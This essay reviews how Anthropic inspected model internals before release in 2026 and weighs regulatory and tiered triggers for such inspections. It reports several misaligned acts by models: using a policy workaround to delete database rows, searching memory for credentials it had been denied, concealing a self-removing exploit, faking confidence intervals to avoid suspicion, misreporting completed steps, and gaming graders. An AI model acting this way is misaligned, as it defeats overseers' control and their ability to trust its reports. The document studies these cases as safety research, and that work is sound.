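Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, which reports, among other things, what its staff found inside the model. This work goes back at least to the diffing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during its training in 2025, which Jiralerspong and Bricken mention. Between February and July 2026, it grew from separate investigations into routine monitoring. The cards are the company's own account, with examples it chose, so they are better evidence of what Anthropic did than of how well its methods work.

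Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes experiments with sparse autoencoder latents, attribution graphs and activation oracles. Attribution graphs map how latents in earlier layers feed into later ones and finally into the next token. Activation oracles are language models that describe activations in words. The company also compared models' internals, and suppressed the directions linked to evaluation awareness to see whether Opus 4.6 behaved differently.

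An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that translating the model's activations into text helped researchers find the training data that caused this. That gave developers something to fix, whereas behavioural tests alone would only have shown that the fault existed.

### Turning activations into text

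An activation oracle is a copy of a language model that engineers have modified to take an activation as input and trained to write text about it. In a version that Adam Karvonen and others published in 2025, the training is supervised, meaning each example comes with a correct answer. For instance, the trainers might record an activation from a French sentence, ask the oracle what language the text was in, and train it to answer "French".

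The difficulty is that nobody has correct answers to the questions that matter most, such as whether a model is treating a conversation as a test. Anthropic trained its oracles without such answers and later renamed them activation verbalizers to mark the difference. The full method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), uses three copies of the model:

1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the target, a frozen copy of the model, and collect its activations.
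2. The verbalizer takes one activation and writes an explanation of it.
3. The reconstructor reads only that explanation and tries to rebuild the activation.
4. Training makes explanations that lead to accurate reconstructions more likely, and improves the reconstructor at the same time.

For example, suppose a model's activation is (1, 2) while it overpraises a mediocre poem. If the verbalizer writes "a review of a poem" and the reconstructor turns this into (2, 1), the squared error is 2. If the verbalizer writes "exaggerated praise for a weak poem" and the reconstructor produces (1.1, 1.9), the error is only 0.02, so training favours the second explanation. The explanation is a sentence rather than a sparse autoencoder's list of latents, so nobody has to label a million latents afterwards.

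The same scoring rule can let invented details go unpenalized. Suppose the verbalizer writes "exaggerated praise for a weak poem about the sea", but the poem was about a horse. If the reconstructor ignores the poem's subject, the error stays at 0.02 and training does not discourage the mistake. In a real example from Anthropic, an explanation included a false claim that the text contained a phrase about wearing a white jacket. A reader can catch this error by checking the text. An invented claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch, so the company looks for themes that recur across many explanations and tries to confirm them with other methods.

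In one experiment, the company trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An auditor using NLAs identified the motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, without seeing the training data. Without NLAs the rate was under 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. That is a large improvement, but the auditor still failed in at least 85 per cent of attempts, so one investigation isn't enough to clear a model.

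Training NLAs takes a lot of computing because it uses reinforcement learning on two copies of a language model. The announcement gives no figure, but a rough estimate is possible for the hypothetical model with P = 10¹¹ active parameters. Suppose training uses 10 million explanations of 300 tokens each. For each token, the verbalizer needs about 2P operations to generate it and 6P to learn from it, and the reconstructor needs another 6P. The total is 14 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10⁹, or 4.2 × 10²¹ operations. That takes about 2,300 GPU-hours and costs $7,000, compared with about 1,350 GPU-hours for a million-latent dictionary. The number of explanations is a guess, and chips generate text less efficiently than they read it, so the true cost could easily be several times higher.

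An NLA is also slow because it writes hundreds of tokens for each activation. On the same assumptions, explaining every token in a 100,000-token transcript costs about $10, while explaining 50 sampled tokens costs about half a cent. A probe can score the whole transcript for almost nothing. Anthropic therefore considers NLAs impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

### Twenty-four hours before internal use

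In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. With earlier models, employees could start using a new snapshot in internal tools as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, early signs of strong capabilities led the company to add a 24-hour alignment review, during which it kept the first deployable version out of tools such as Claude Code, where a model can run commands on the company's own systems.

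A team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen light assessments in parallel. Of those that Anthropic lists, only one clearly involved the model's activations. It was a version of the automated behavioural audit with the new model's evaluation awareness suppressed. In this audit, one model invents scenarios for the new model and another scores its behaviour. Staff can find the directions to suppress by comparing activations on pairs of prompts, so the method doesn't need a dictionary. By the earlier estimate, training a new dictionary would take a day or two on 64 GPUs, so it probably would not have fitted into the window.

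The other assessments examined behaviour. Staff tested how well the model could evade safeguards and how much it could work out without writing down its reasoning. They replayed a week of real internal coding requests, and security specialists tried to persuade it to steal its own weights.

The review found no evidence of coherent harmful goals, and the team recommended going ahead. The snapshot refused to steal weights or cryptographic keys, but it was better than its predecessor at hiding side tasks from a monitor and sometimes claimed to have completed steps that it had made up. Anthropic made the snapshot available internally on 24 February, 42 days before publishing the system card.

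The most worrying behaviour appeared only after the review, during monitored internal use. In several sessions, for example, early versions searched the memory of running programs for credentials that staff had chosen not to give them. Anthropic concluded that the review had not tested the model hard enough in long sessions. The automated auditor struggles to fake long transcripts, and rare behaviours appear only across many transcripts. Limiting access to a small group also meant the model met fewer kinds of situations, and the short window encouraged staff to concentrate on blatant failures.

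The company still thought the exercise worthwhile and plans to repeat it, with a rehearsal on an even earlier snapshot to find faults in the tests themselves. A rehearsal would also help with internal tools, because staff could train a dictionary and choose the directions before the timed exercise begins. Neither change would fix the main problem, which was that the tests didn't include the situations in which the model misbehaved, and an internal tool reads activations only from the transcripts it is given.

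### What the longer inspection of Mythos Preview found

The company did most of its internal work outside that window. It trained one sparse autoencoder on a snapshot from post-training, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and used it to monitor reinforcement learning. An automated pipeline first found latents for a prepared list of concepts, including deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend). At intervals, staff sampled training transcripts and recorded the highest strength each latent reached. They flagged a transcript if any of these exceeded the 99th percentile for a comparison set.

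A threshold like this produces many false alarms. If the list had 50 latents that fired independently, the pipeline would flag about 40 per cent of ordinary transcripts. Claude therefore grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded those where a latent had fired for a harmless reason, such as the model reading a text about deception. Researchers then read the most concerning of the rest.

In one episode, the task required the model to delete some files, but a bug left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A latent labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired as the model considered this. The solution was valid, so a check of the final output would probably have passed it. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions more generally. The monitoring revealed a fault in the training task, which a developer can repair.

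Internal evidence added less in some of the more dramatic cases. An early version of the model was instructed not to read certain database records, but an overly broad search returned the answer by accident. The model submitted the leaked figure and widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion. Latents related to cheating and avoiding suspicion fired, but the model had already written in its reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The activations did provide evidence that the search was accidental, because no worrying latent fired at that point.

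In another case, the model found a way to edit files without permission and designed the exploit to remove itself afterwards. A comment in the code gave the innocent and plausible reason that this kept later file comparisons clean. But the verbalizer's explanation at that point included the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection", and latents for strategic manipulation also fired. Agreement between two tools is better evidence than one tool's result, although both read the activations of the same model and neither proves why it acted.

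Staff also steered some latents to test their effects. During one of the searches for credentials, a latent labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Weakening it made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also reduced the search, because the model stopped and refused the task as unsafe. Anthropic thinks the latent represents both the risky act and disapproval of it. If a team compares two versions of a model, a rise in such a latent's strength could therefore mean more risky behaviour or more refusals.

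Staff also used the verbalizer to estimate evaluation awareness. They removed scenarios that openly mentioned testing from the behavioural audit, then applied the verbalizer to the activation just before each of the model's replies. About 7.6 per cent of replies showed evaluation awareness in the verbalizer's explanation, the reply's text or both, and another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous. In most of the clear cases, the model did not mention a test in its text. Only seven of about 2,700 replies from real internal use showed signs of evaluation awareness. The percentages are rough, because a separate probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

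To find out whether evaluation awareness affected the tests, staff suppressed three related directions in an early version of the model and ran the audit again. The model cooperated somewhat more with misuse, but still misbehaved less overall than Opus 4.6 did without suppression. This is probably the most useful internal result for a release decision, because it suggests that evaluation awareness made the model look somewhat safer in the audit than it was, but not by enough to change the overall ranking.

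### Monitoring every transcript

Anthropic launched Opus 4.7 nine days after publishing the Mythos Preview card, and monitored the model's activations for concerning behaviour in much the same way. By 28 May it had done so again for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 describes some concerning hints of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about how the model's outputs would be graded. These seemed to have only modest effects on behaviour, but the company considered the trends worth watching.

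The coverage expanded with Claude Mythos 5, which launched in June and has the same weights as Fable 5. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had sampled training transcripts at intervals. The *System Card* (2026) for the two new models reports that Anthropic ran probes on every transcript during most of post-training. Claude again grouped and filtered the highest-scoring transcripts, and staff read the worst.

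The NLA was used only at the next stage, when a Claude-based investigator applied it to concerning transcripts and looked for places where its explanations did not match the model's stated reasoning. This setup resembles the cascades that screen users' requests and has the same weakness, since the slower tool is never used on a transcript that no probe or other monitor flags.

In one flagged transcript, the model was asked to search a knowledge base exhaustively. It made a single search, declared that no relevant papers existed and stopped. The explanations of its last message referred to an exhausted token budget, although it had 2.43 million tokens left. Nothing in its answer suggested this cause. If the explanations are right, the developer has a specific problem to fix, and could test this by changing how the task reports the remaining budget.

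In another case, a probe's name had little to do with the real problem it helped find. A probe for "feeling bored" flagged a coding session in which the model had copied from a reference solution in the project's history and then presented the work as ordinary engineering.

Anthropic also warns against taking one of its examples at face value. In a simulated conversation, the model calmly declined to consent to retraining and said that it would not resist. The verbalizer's explanations of its activations included phrases about weighing sabotage and treating the company as an adversary. But the verbalizer might have produced those phrases simply because the conversation was about autonomy and retraining. Anthropic treats an explanation as evidence that the activations are associated with an idea, but not as proof that the model is reasoning about it or acting on it.

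The longest internal study for this release looked at grader awareness, meaning signs in the activations that the model represents its work as something a grader will score. Staff took 50 random tokens from each coding transcript, ran the NLA on their activations and had Claude judge the explanations. Most of the awareness was passive, but in some transcripts the explanations described choices made to please the grader. Almost all of these were in training tasks that Anthropic had already classed as easy to exploit. Probes mostly agreed with the NLA there. Sparse autoencoders did not detect grader awareness, and Anthropic suspects that they lacked suitable latents or that its method of interpreting them was poor.

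When staff used steering to suppress grader awareness, the model was less likely to praise its own conduct or announce that it had followed instructions, and it earned less reward on those tasks. The substance of its solutions seemed to change little. Grader awareness was also low in transcripts from internal use. Anthropic concluded that the effects were mostly superficial. This fits the evidence, although Anthropic did not test whether strengthening the awareness would make the model exploit tasks more.

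For Opus 5, the published internal work was narrower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes an NLA investigation of transcripts that its monitoring had flagged. Claude grouped the investigator's findings and staff reviewed the result. Six themes came up most often:

- treating a task as something a grader would score
- recognising that an action was destructive or outside the request
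- classifying a user or scenario as manipulative
- recognising that invented facts were invented
- describing notes for later sessions as self-preservation
- representing the user as having approved a destructive action when the user had not

The last theme is the most useful for someone deciding how much freedom to give the model. In one transcript, a policy had blocked the model from deleting rows in a production database. In its reasoning, the model considered using a workaround or handing the task back to the user, and it chose the workaround without asking. Just before it acted, the NLA explanations suggested that the user had approved the deletion, though no approval appears in the transcript. If this is a real pattern, an explicit confirmation step might prevent some of the damage. But an NLA can invent details, including an approval, and Anthropic describes no second method that confirmed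 this reading.

### Which checkpoint did they inspect?

Most of this work used checkpoints other than the one that customers received.

| Analysis | Checkpoint examined |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, sparse autoencoder | Trained on one post-training snapshot |
| Mythos Preview, activation verbalizer | Trained from an earlier version |
| Mythos Preview, test for encoded reasoning | Reasoning from an earlier checkpoint, after most of the reinforcement learning |
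| Mythos 5, probes on training transcripts | The model as it changed through most of post-training |
| Mythos 5, grader awareness | A version that differed from the final model in important ways |
| Opus 5, NLA investigation | Largely an early snapshot |

The schedule probably explains much of this, since an investigation takes weeks and training continues in the meantime. Anthropic explicitly cites the schedule only for the test for encoded reasoning, which looks for information hidden in the wording or punctuation of a model's written reasoning. That test doesn't inspect activations, but the same time pressure applied.

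Anthropic staff took 9,000 mathematics transcripts from an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview and had another model paraphrase the reasoning. They then trained one copy of the base model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases. If the original wording had hidden anything useful, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done worse on mathematics, but the two performed about equally well. Staff used the earlier checkpoint because the test took so many resources.

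The company believes that the final model would give similar results, because encoded reasoning should emerge gradually if it emerges at all, and the checkpoint came after most of the reinforcement learning. This argument is sensible, but it rests on an expectation about how the habit would develop. The Mythos 5 work offers some indirect evidence that such habits build up over time. When staff measured grader awareness across a series of snapshots, it rose during training in the easily exploited tasks. A gradual build-up also means that a test on an early snapshot will tend to underestimate the habit.

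Anthropic's broader argument for trusting its tests of Mythos 5 is that previous Claude models have behaved in use much as pre-release tests suggested. The company also considers a dramatic change unlikely between models as apparently similar as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. This argument is more reassuring about ordinary behaviour than about rare behaviour, because Mythos Preview itself surprised the company after its first review.

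Two findings from Mythos Preview count against assuming that results from one snapshot hold for another. First, the model's behaviour improved a lot late in training. All the severe incidents came from earlier versions, before some of the most effective changes to the training, and staff saw no clear cover-ups in the final model. Second, staff found that the effect of individual latents on behaviour often changed during post-training. Evidence on base and chat models suggests that an old dictionary may still reconstruct the new activations well, but a latent's effect when steered in one snapshot may be different in the next.

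These points matter most for Opus 5. Anthropic notes that the activations came from an earlier snapshot, but in its account of that work it does not argue that the findings apply to the released model. Its other checks used versions closer to the release. For example, staff reviewed the final model's answers to cybersecurity tests and a near-final model's answers to AI research tests. The internal findings are still useful for deciding which problems to look for, but they can't rule out problems in the released model that were absent from the early snapshot.

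Repeating the investigation on the final weights should not take much computing. Replaying 1,000 flagged transcripts of 50,000 tokens each through the hypothetical model would take about six GPU-hours, and explaining 50 tokens from each would add about $5. The main expenses would be a verbalizer that fits the final checkpoint, at roughly $7,000 by the earlier estimate, and the time of the people who read the results. Briefly training the existing verbalizer further might be enough, as it was for some sparse autoencoders, but nobody seems to have published a test of that.

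### What the findings changed

Internal findings affected Anthropic's training more clearly than its releases. For both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, the company says it sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring had revealed. It never used the readings themselves as a training signal, which avoids the risk, described earlier, of training against a probe.

Not every finding led to a fix. The company did not change the training process in direct response to its concerns about grader awareness in Mythos 5. It did change the training of Mythos Preview to reduce reckless actions, but it had learned about those actions mainly from internal use, and the work on activations helped explain them.

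In its accounts of the internal inspection of Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Opus 5, Anthropic does not report any finding that delayed or blocked a release. It did withhold Mythos Preview from general sale, but that was because staff testing its capabilities found that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The 24-hour review could have kept Mythos Preview out of internal tools, but the model was approved.

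Internal evidence influenced the releases less directly, by helping Anthropic decide how far to trust its other tests. The company gives the limited effect of suppressing evaluation awareness as one reason for its confidence in the tests of Mythos 5. But its three measures of that awareness (probes, NLAs and follow-up questions to the model) agreed only weakly with one another. Either they measure different things or some of them are unreliable, so the suppression result supports that confidence only modestly.

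The whole alignment assessment of Mythos Preview, including the behavioural tests, took many hundreds of hours of expert time, about the same scale as the 500 hours assumed earlier for examining 500 latents closely. A company that wanted to do both would have to hire more people or wait longer. Anthropic seems to have kept the hours down by having Claude do the first reading.

Other developers have published related work, but neither OpenAI's persona study nor Google DeepMind's misuse probes for Gemini checked whether a model about to launch had picked up a bad tendency. It is unclear whether either company now routinely inspects a model's internals before release.

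## Which updates should get a full inspection?

Mythos Preview received hundreds of hours of expert time. No company could do that for every build and system prompt edit, so it needs a way to choose which ones to inspect fully. Laws and company policies already specify which changes require a new risk assessment, but they were written to address risk in general rather than a model's internals.

### Legal triggers

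The most detailed rules are in the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired working groups on its safety chapter, which covers highly capable models that the AI Act treats as a systemic risk. Signing is optional. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the Act, which the European Commission could enforce against them from 2 August 2026.

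A company that signs the Code must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market, and send the EU's AI Office a report on the assessment. It must update the report if it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety "has been materially undermined". One example in the Code is a material change in the model's abilities or tendencies through "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute" (the computing a model uses to answer). Other examples are new uses, serious incidents and better evaluation methods. If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model, though it can reuse parts of the old one that still apply.

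This wording clearly covers new post-training. It may also cover some prompt edits, such as one that gives an assistant a new tool. But a company can act on a material change only if it has measured it. Post-training made one version of GPT-4o sycophantic, for example, and OpenAI didn't find out until after the release.

Between full assessments, the Code requires "lighter-touch model evaluations", such as automated tests. Each company chooses when to run them, for example after a certain amount of training or at a particular stage of development, and must justify its choice. It must also update the reports on its most capable models every six months, unless a model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. Since February 2026, Anthropic has never gone much more than ten weeks without releasing a new Opus model, so new launches would probably trigger more of its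 assessments than the six-month rule.

The Code reduces the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The new model must meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question.
- It scores no higher than the reference on light benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
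- The company knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

Such a model doesn't need outside evaluators or six-monthly updates. If the reference later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers can include all of this in a system card. The section does not define "substantially modified", but these large developers must explain in a published framework how they decide whether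 a modification counts as substantial.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same trigger. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports, but New York can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amended act on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law settles whether a new system prompt counts as a modified model.

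None of these rules requires a company to inspect a model's internals. The Code comes closest. It requires companies to give evaluation teams "access to model activations" and other technical details, but only "as appropriate". Its examples of evaluation methods include question sets, red teaming and model organisms, but not interpretability. But it requires evaluations to be at least state of the art, so regulators could come to expect internal inspection if it became an established method. New York's new oversight office can also add reporting requirements.

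### Triggers that companies set themselves

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds a Risk Report every three to six months. Each Risk Report covers every model on public sale, plus internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that these reports go further than system cards because they also assess the overall risk. Anthropic has been launching models about every 23 days, so one Risk Report might cover four to eight launch days.

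Two events require a separate analysis sooner. One is the public release of a model that Anthropic judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. The other is a finding that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those already analysed. This finding starts a 30-day deadline.

In an earlier commitment, made when it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised a report on sabotage risk for every later frontier model "clearly exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". It published one for Opus 4.6. Because the baseline is fixed, a series of small gains can't escape review. But the commitment covers only gains in capability, so a model that was no more capable than Opus 4.5 but more inclined to deceive would not have triggered a report.

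Under the policy, Anthropic plans alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability" if its models become able to replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. This branch of interpretability tries to work out a model's internal calculations. Anthropic already does some of this work, as its system cards show, but the policy doesn't specify which releases should get it.

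### The case for tiers, and the case against

The simplest argument for tiers is that people's time is limited. A team that gives every change equal attention will read a few latents for each and understand none of them well. Some of the findings on Mythos Preview, such as the "guilt" latent that exposed a broken training task, came from researchers reading flagged transcripts closely. For a light update, the team can also reuse much of its work on the previous version, including a dictionary that mostly still fits and labelled prompts for probes, so a full inspection would mostly confirm what the company already knew. The Code takes a similar approach, calling for scrutiny in proportion to risk and letting companies avoid duplicate work.

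The first objection is that a small change can have a large effect. Three lines in a prompt contributed to Grok's hate speech, one line lowered Claude Code's quality, and a routine update made GPT-4o sycophantic. Sorting these updates by lines edited or training steps run would have put most of them in the lowest tier.

I think this objection is right about tiers based on the size of the edit, but weaker against tiers based on its measured effect. In that system, every change, however small, would get the same automatic checks, and the results would decide how much further inspection it needs. The company can calibrate the checks by comparing several builds intended to behave identically, then look closer at any update whose results fall outside their normal spread. It could also move some changes up a tier in advance, such as a new reward signal or a new tool.

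Automatic checks will still miss some faults. To estimate how many, a company could pick a few low-tier updates at random and inspect them fully. A precise estimate would take time. Even if ten inspections in a row found no serious fault, about a quarter of low-tier updates could still have one, because at that rate ten clean results would occur about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

The second objection is that if each version is compared only with its predecessor, many small changes can add up without any one of them attracting attention.

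### Comparing with a fixed reference

Suppose a company measures the average strength of a flattery latent on the same stored conversations for each version, and investigates if the reading rises by more than 0.3 from one version to the next. Six updates in a row each raise it by 0.2. None of these increases triggers an investigation, but after the sixth update the reading is 1.2 above where it started. Comparing each version with the starting version would have triggered an investigation at the second update, when the total increase reached 0.4.

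Harmless variation adds up too. If each update moved the reading by 0.2 in a random direction, the typical distance from the starting version after six updates would be 0.2 × √6, or about 0.49. A fixed limit of 0.3 would therefore produce more and more false alarms as updates accumulated. One remedy is to let the limit grow with the square root of the number of updates. The steady rise would then cross it at the third update, when the total is 0.6 and the limit is 0.3 × √3, or about 0.52.

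The company still needs to compare the new version with its predecessor to identify which update caused a change, because a difference from a reference six versions old mixes the effects of six updates.

The extra computing is small as long as the versions share a pretrained base. The company can store the reference's activations and answers, so comparing latent strengths adds almost no computing and comparing answers adds at most about $100. The reading adds more work, since another 40 claims about the answers take ten hours and each extra latent takes about an hour. The dictionary also has to keep its latents in the same positions through repeated warm starts. Their meanings may shift along the way, and the flattery measurement would then no longer track the same thing.

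A newly pretrained base model's activations can't be compared directly with the old model's, because the two sets have no fixed relation. Comparing the models' answers still works. A cross-architecture crosscoder may also work, but for the hypothetical model it would cost about $8,000 to train and perhaps take weeks to interpret.

The first inspection takes the most work. It needs to cover the reference version thoroughly, because comparing a later version with it misses any fault they share. The Code's "similarly safe" rule has the same weakness because it also relies on a fixed reference. Anthropic's Opus 4, for instance, was on sale before July 2025, so it could meet the rule's date condition for a reference model without having passed the Code's full assessment.

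### An illustrative schedule for 42 days

The schedule below is the author's own and doesn't describe any company's practice. It uses the hypothetical model and prices from the earlier estimates, and the 42-day gap between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. It assumes the company already has labelled prompts for 20 probes, which would have cost about $260,000 to label by hand.

| Occasion | What runs | Computing | Staff time |
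|---|---|---|---|
| Every build | Refit 20 probes; compare latent strengths on 2,000 stored conversations | $15 | Minutes, unless something stands out |
| Every prompt change | Replay the stored conversations under both prompts; compare activations and answers | $60 | One or two hours |
| Each release candidate | Compare answers and latents with the predecessor and the reference; run diffing agents; continue training the old dictionary | $600 | About 400 hours |
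| Each new pretrained base | Train and label a new dictionary; train a new activation verbalizer; inspect the first assistant closely enough to serve as the reference | $36,000 for one layer | 500 hours or more |

In the first 14 days, engineers produce perhaps ten builds, and the first-tier checks run automatically on each. The company then picks a candidate, which leaves 28 days. That is 20 business days, the period the Code describes as appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods.

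Computing and labelling take two of those business days, which leaves four researchers 13 days each, or about 416 hours in total, to read the results. Checking 80 claims about the answers takes 20 hours and checking the agents' findings takes about 16, so roughly 380 hours remain for latents. At an hour per latent, the team might read the 250 that changed most since the previous version and the 130 that changed most since the reference.

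The last five days are for making decisions and repeating the first-tier checks on the final weights. The repeat is essential if training continued after day 14, because otherwise the company would have inspected a different checkpoint from the one it sells. If the readings have changed by more than they usually vary, researchers should re-examine the latents responsible.

Prompt changes follow no calendar, so their checks have to start automatically whenever the assembled prompt changes, as Grok's failures showed.

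With four prompt changes, computing for the whole cycle costs about $1,000, while 416 hours of reading at $100 an hour cost about $42,000. A larger computing budget would therefore do little to shorten the schedule, though better automatic filtering of latents might. The schedule is weakest when the team finds something serious late, say on day 32. The remaining ten days are probably too few to retrain the model and read the results again, so the company would have to delay the new version, release it with a known fault, or limit who can use it.

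A new pretrained base is harder to fit into 42 days because it may need the third and fourth tiers together. The company could start earlier by training a dictionary on the base model during post-training. Experiments on small models suggest that most of that dictionary would carry over to the assistant.

### Should a release wait for the result?

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He compared the long-term aim to a brain scan that would show whether a model tended to lie or seek power, or had weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit. He wanted the field to hurry because very powerful AI might arrive by 2026 or 2027, and he thought it unacceptable for people to know so little about how such systems work. A deceptive model may also hide its intentions from tests that examine only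 its answers, so an independent view of its internals becomes more valuable as models improve.

Amodei also suggested that governments could require companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. The California and New York laws require summaries of risk assessments, but their lists of required contents don't include interpretability.

If the tools met his target, there would be a strong argument for making every release wait for them, but they seem well short of it so far. In Anthropic's own test on a model with a hidden motivation, an auditor with natural language autoencoders succeeded in at most 15 per cent of attempts. A company that held a release until internal checks found nothing would therefore learn little about the model from that result.

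Waiting also has drawbacks. A new version is often safer in some respects than the one it replaces. Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7, for example, so each week of delay would have kept people on the less honest model. Anthropic's scaling policy argues that if careful developers pause development while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and this applies to some extent to releases as well. A compulsory interpretability test might also tempt companies to train their models to pass it, which could make the readings useless.

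The strongest reply is that a rollback can't undo all harm. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o, but only after people had used the sycophantic model for several days. A model that can attack computer systems could do far more harm in that time.

It seems reasonable to let a specific finding stop a release without requiring a clean result from every tool. If a latent for concealing errors has become much stronger and a second method, such as steering or reading the answers, supports that interpretation, the company should delay the release until it understands why the latent changed. An unexplained change in one latent would justify a few more days of reading, and finding nothing should add only a little confidence. The case for waiting is stronger for the first release from a new pretrained base, because the company has no inspected predecessor to fall back on and its old tools no longer fit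 the model.
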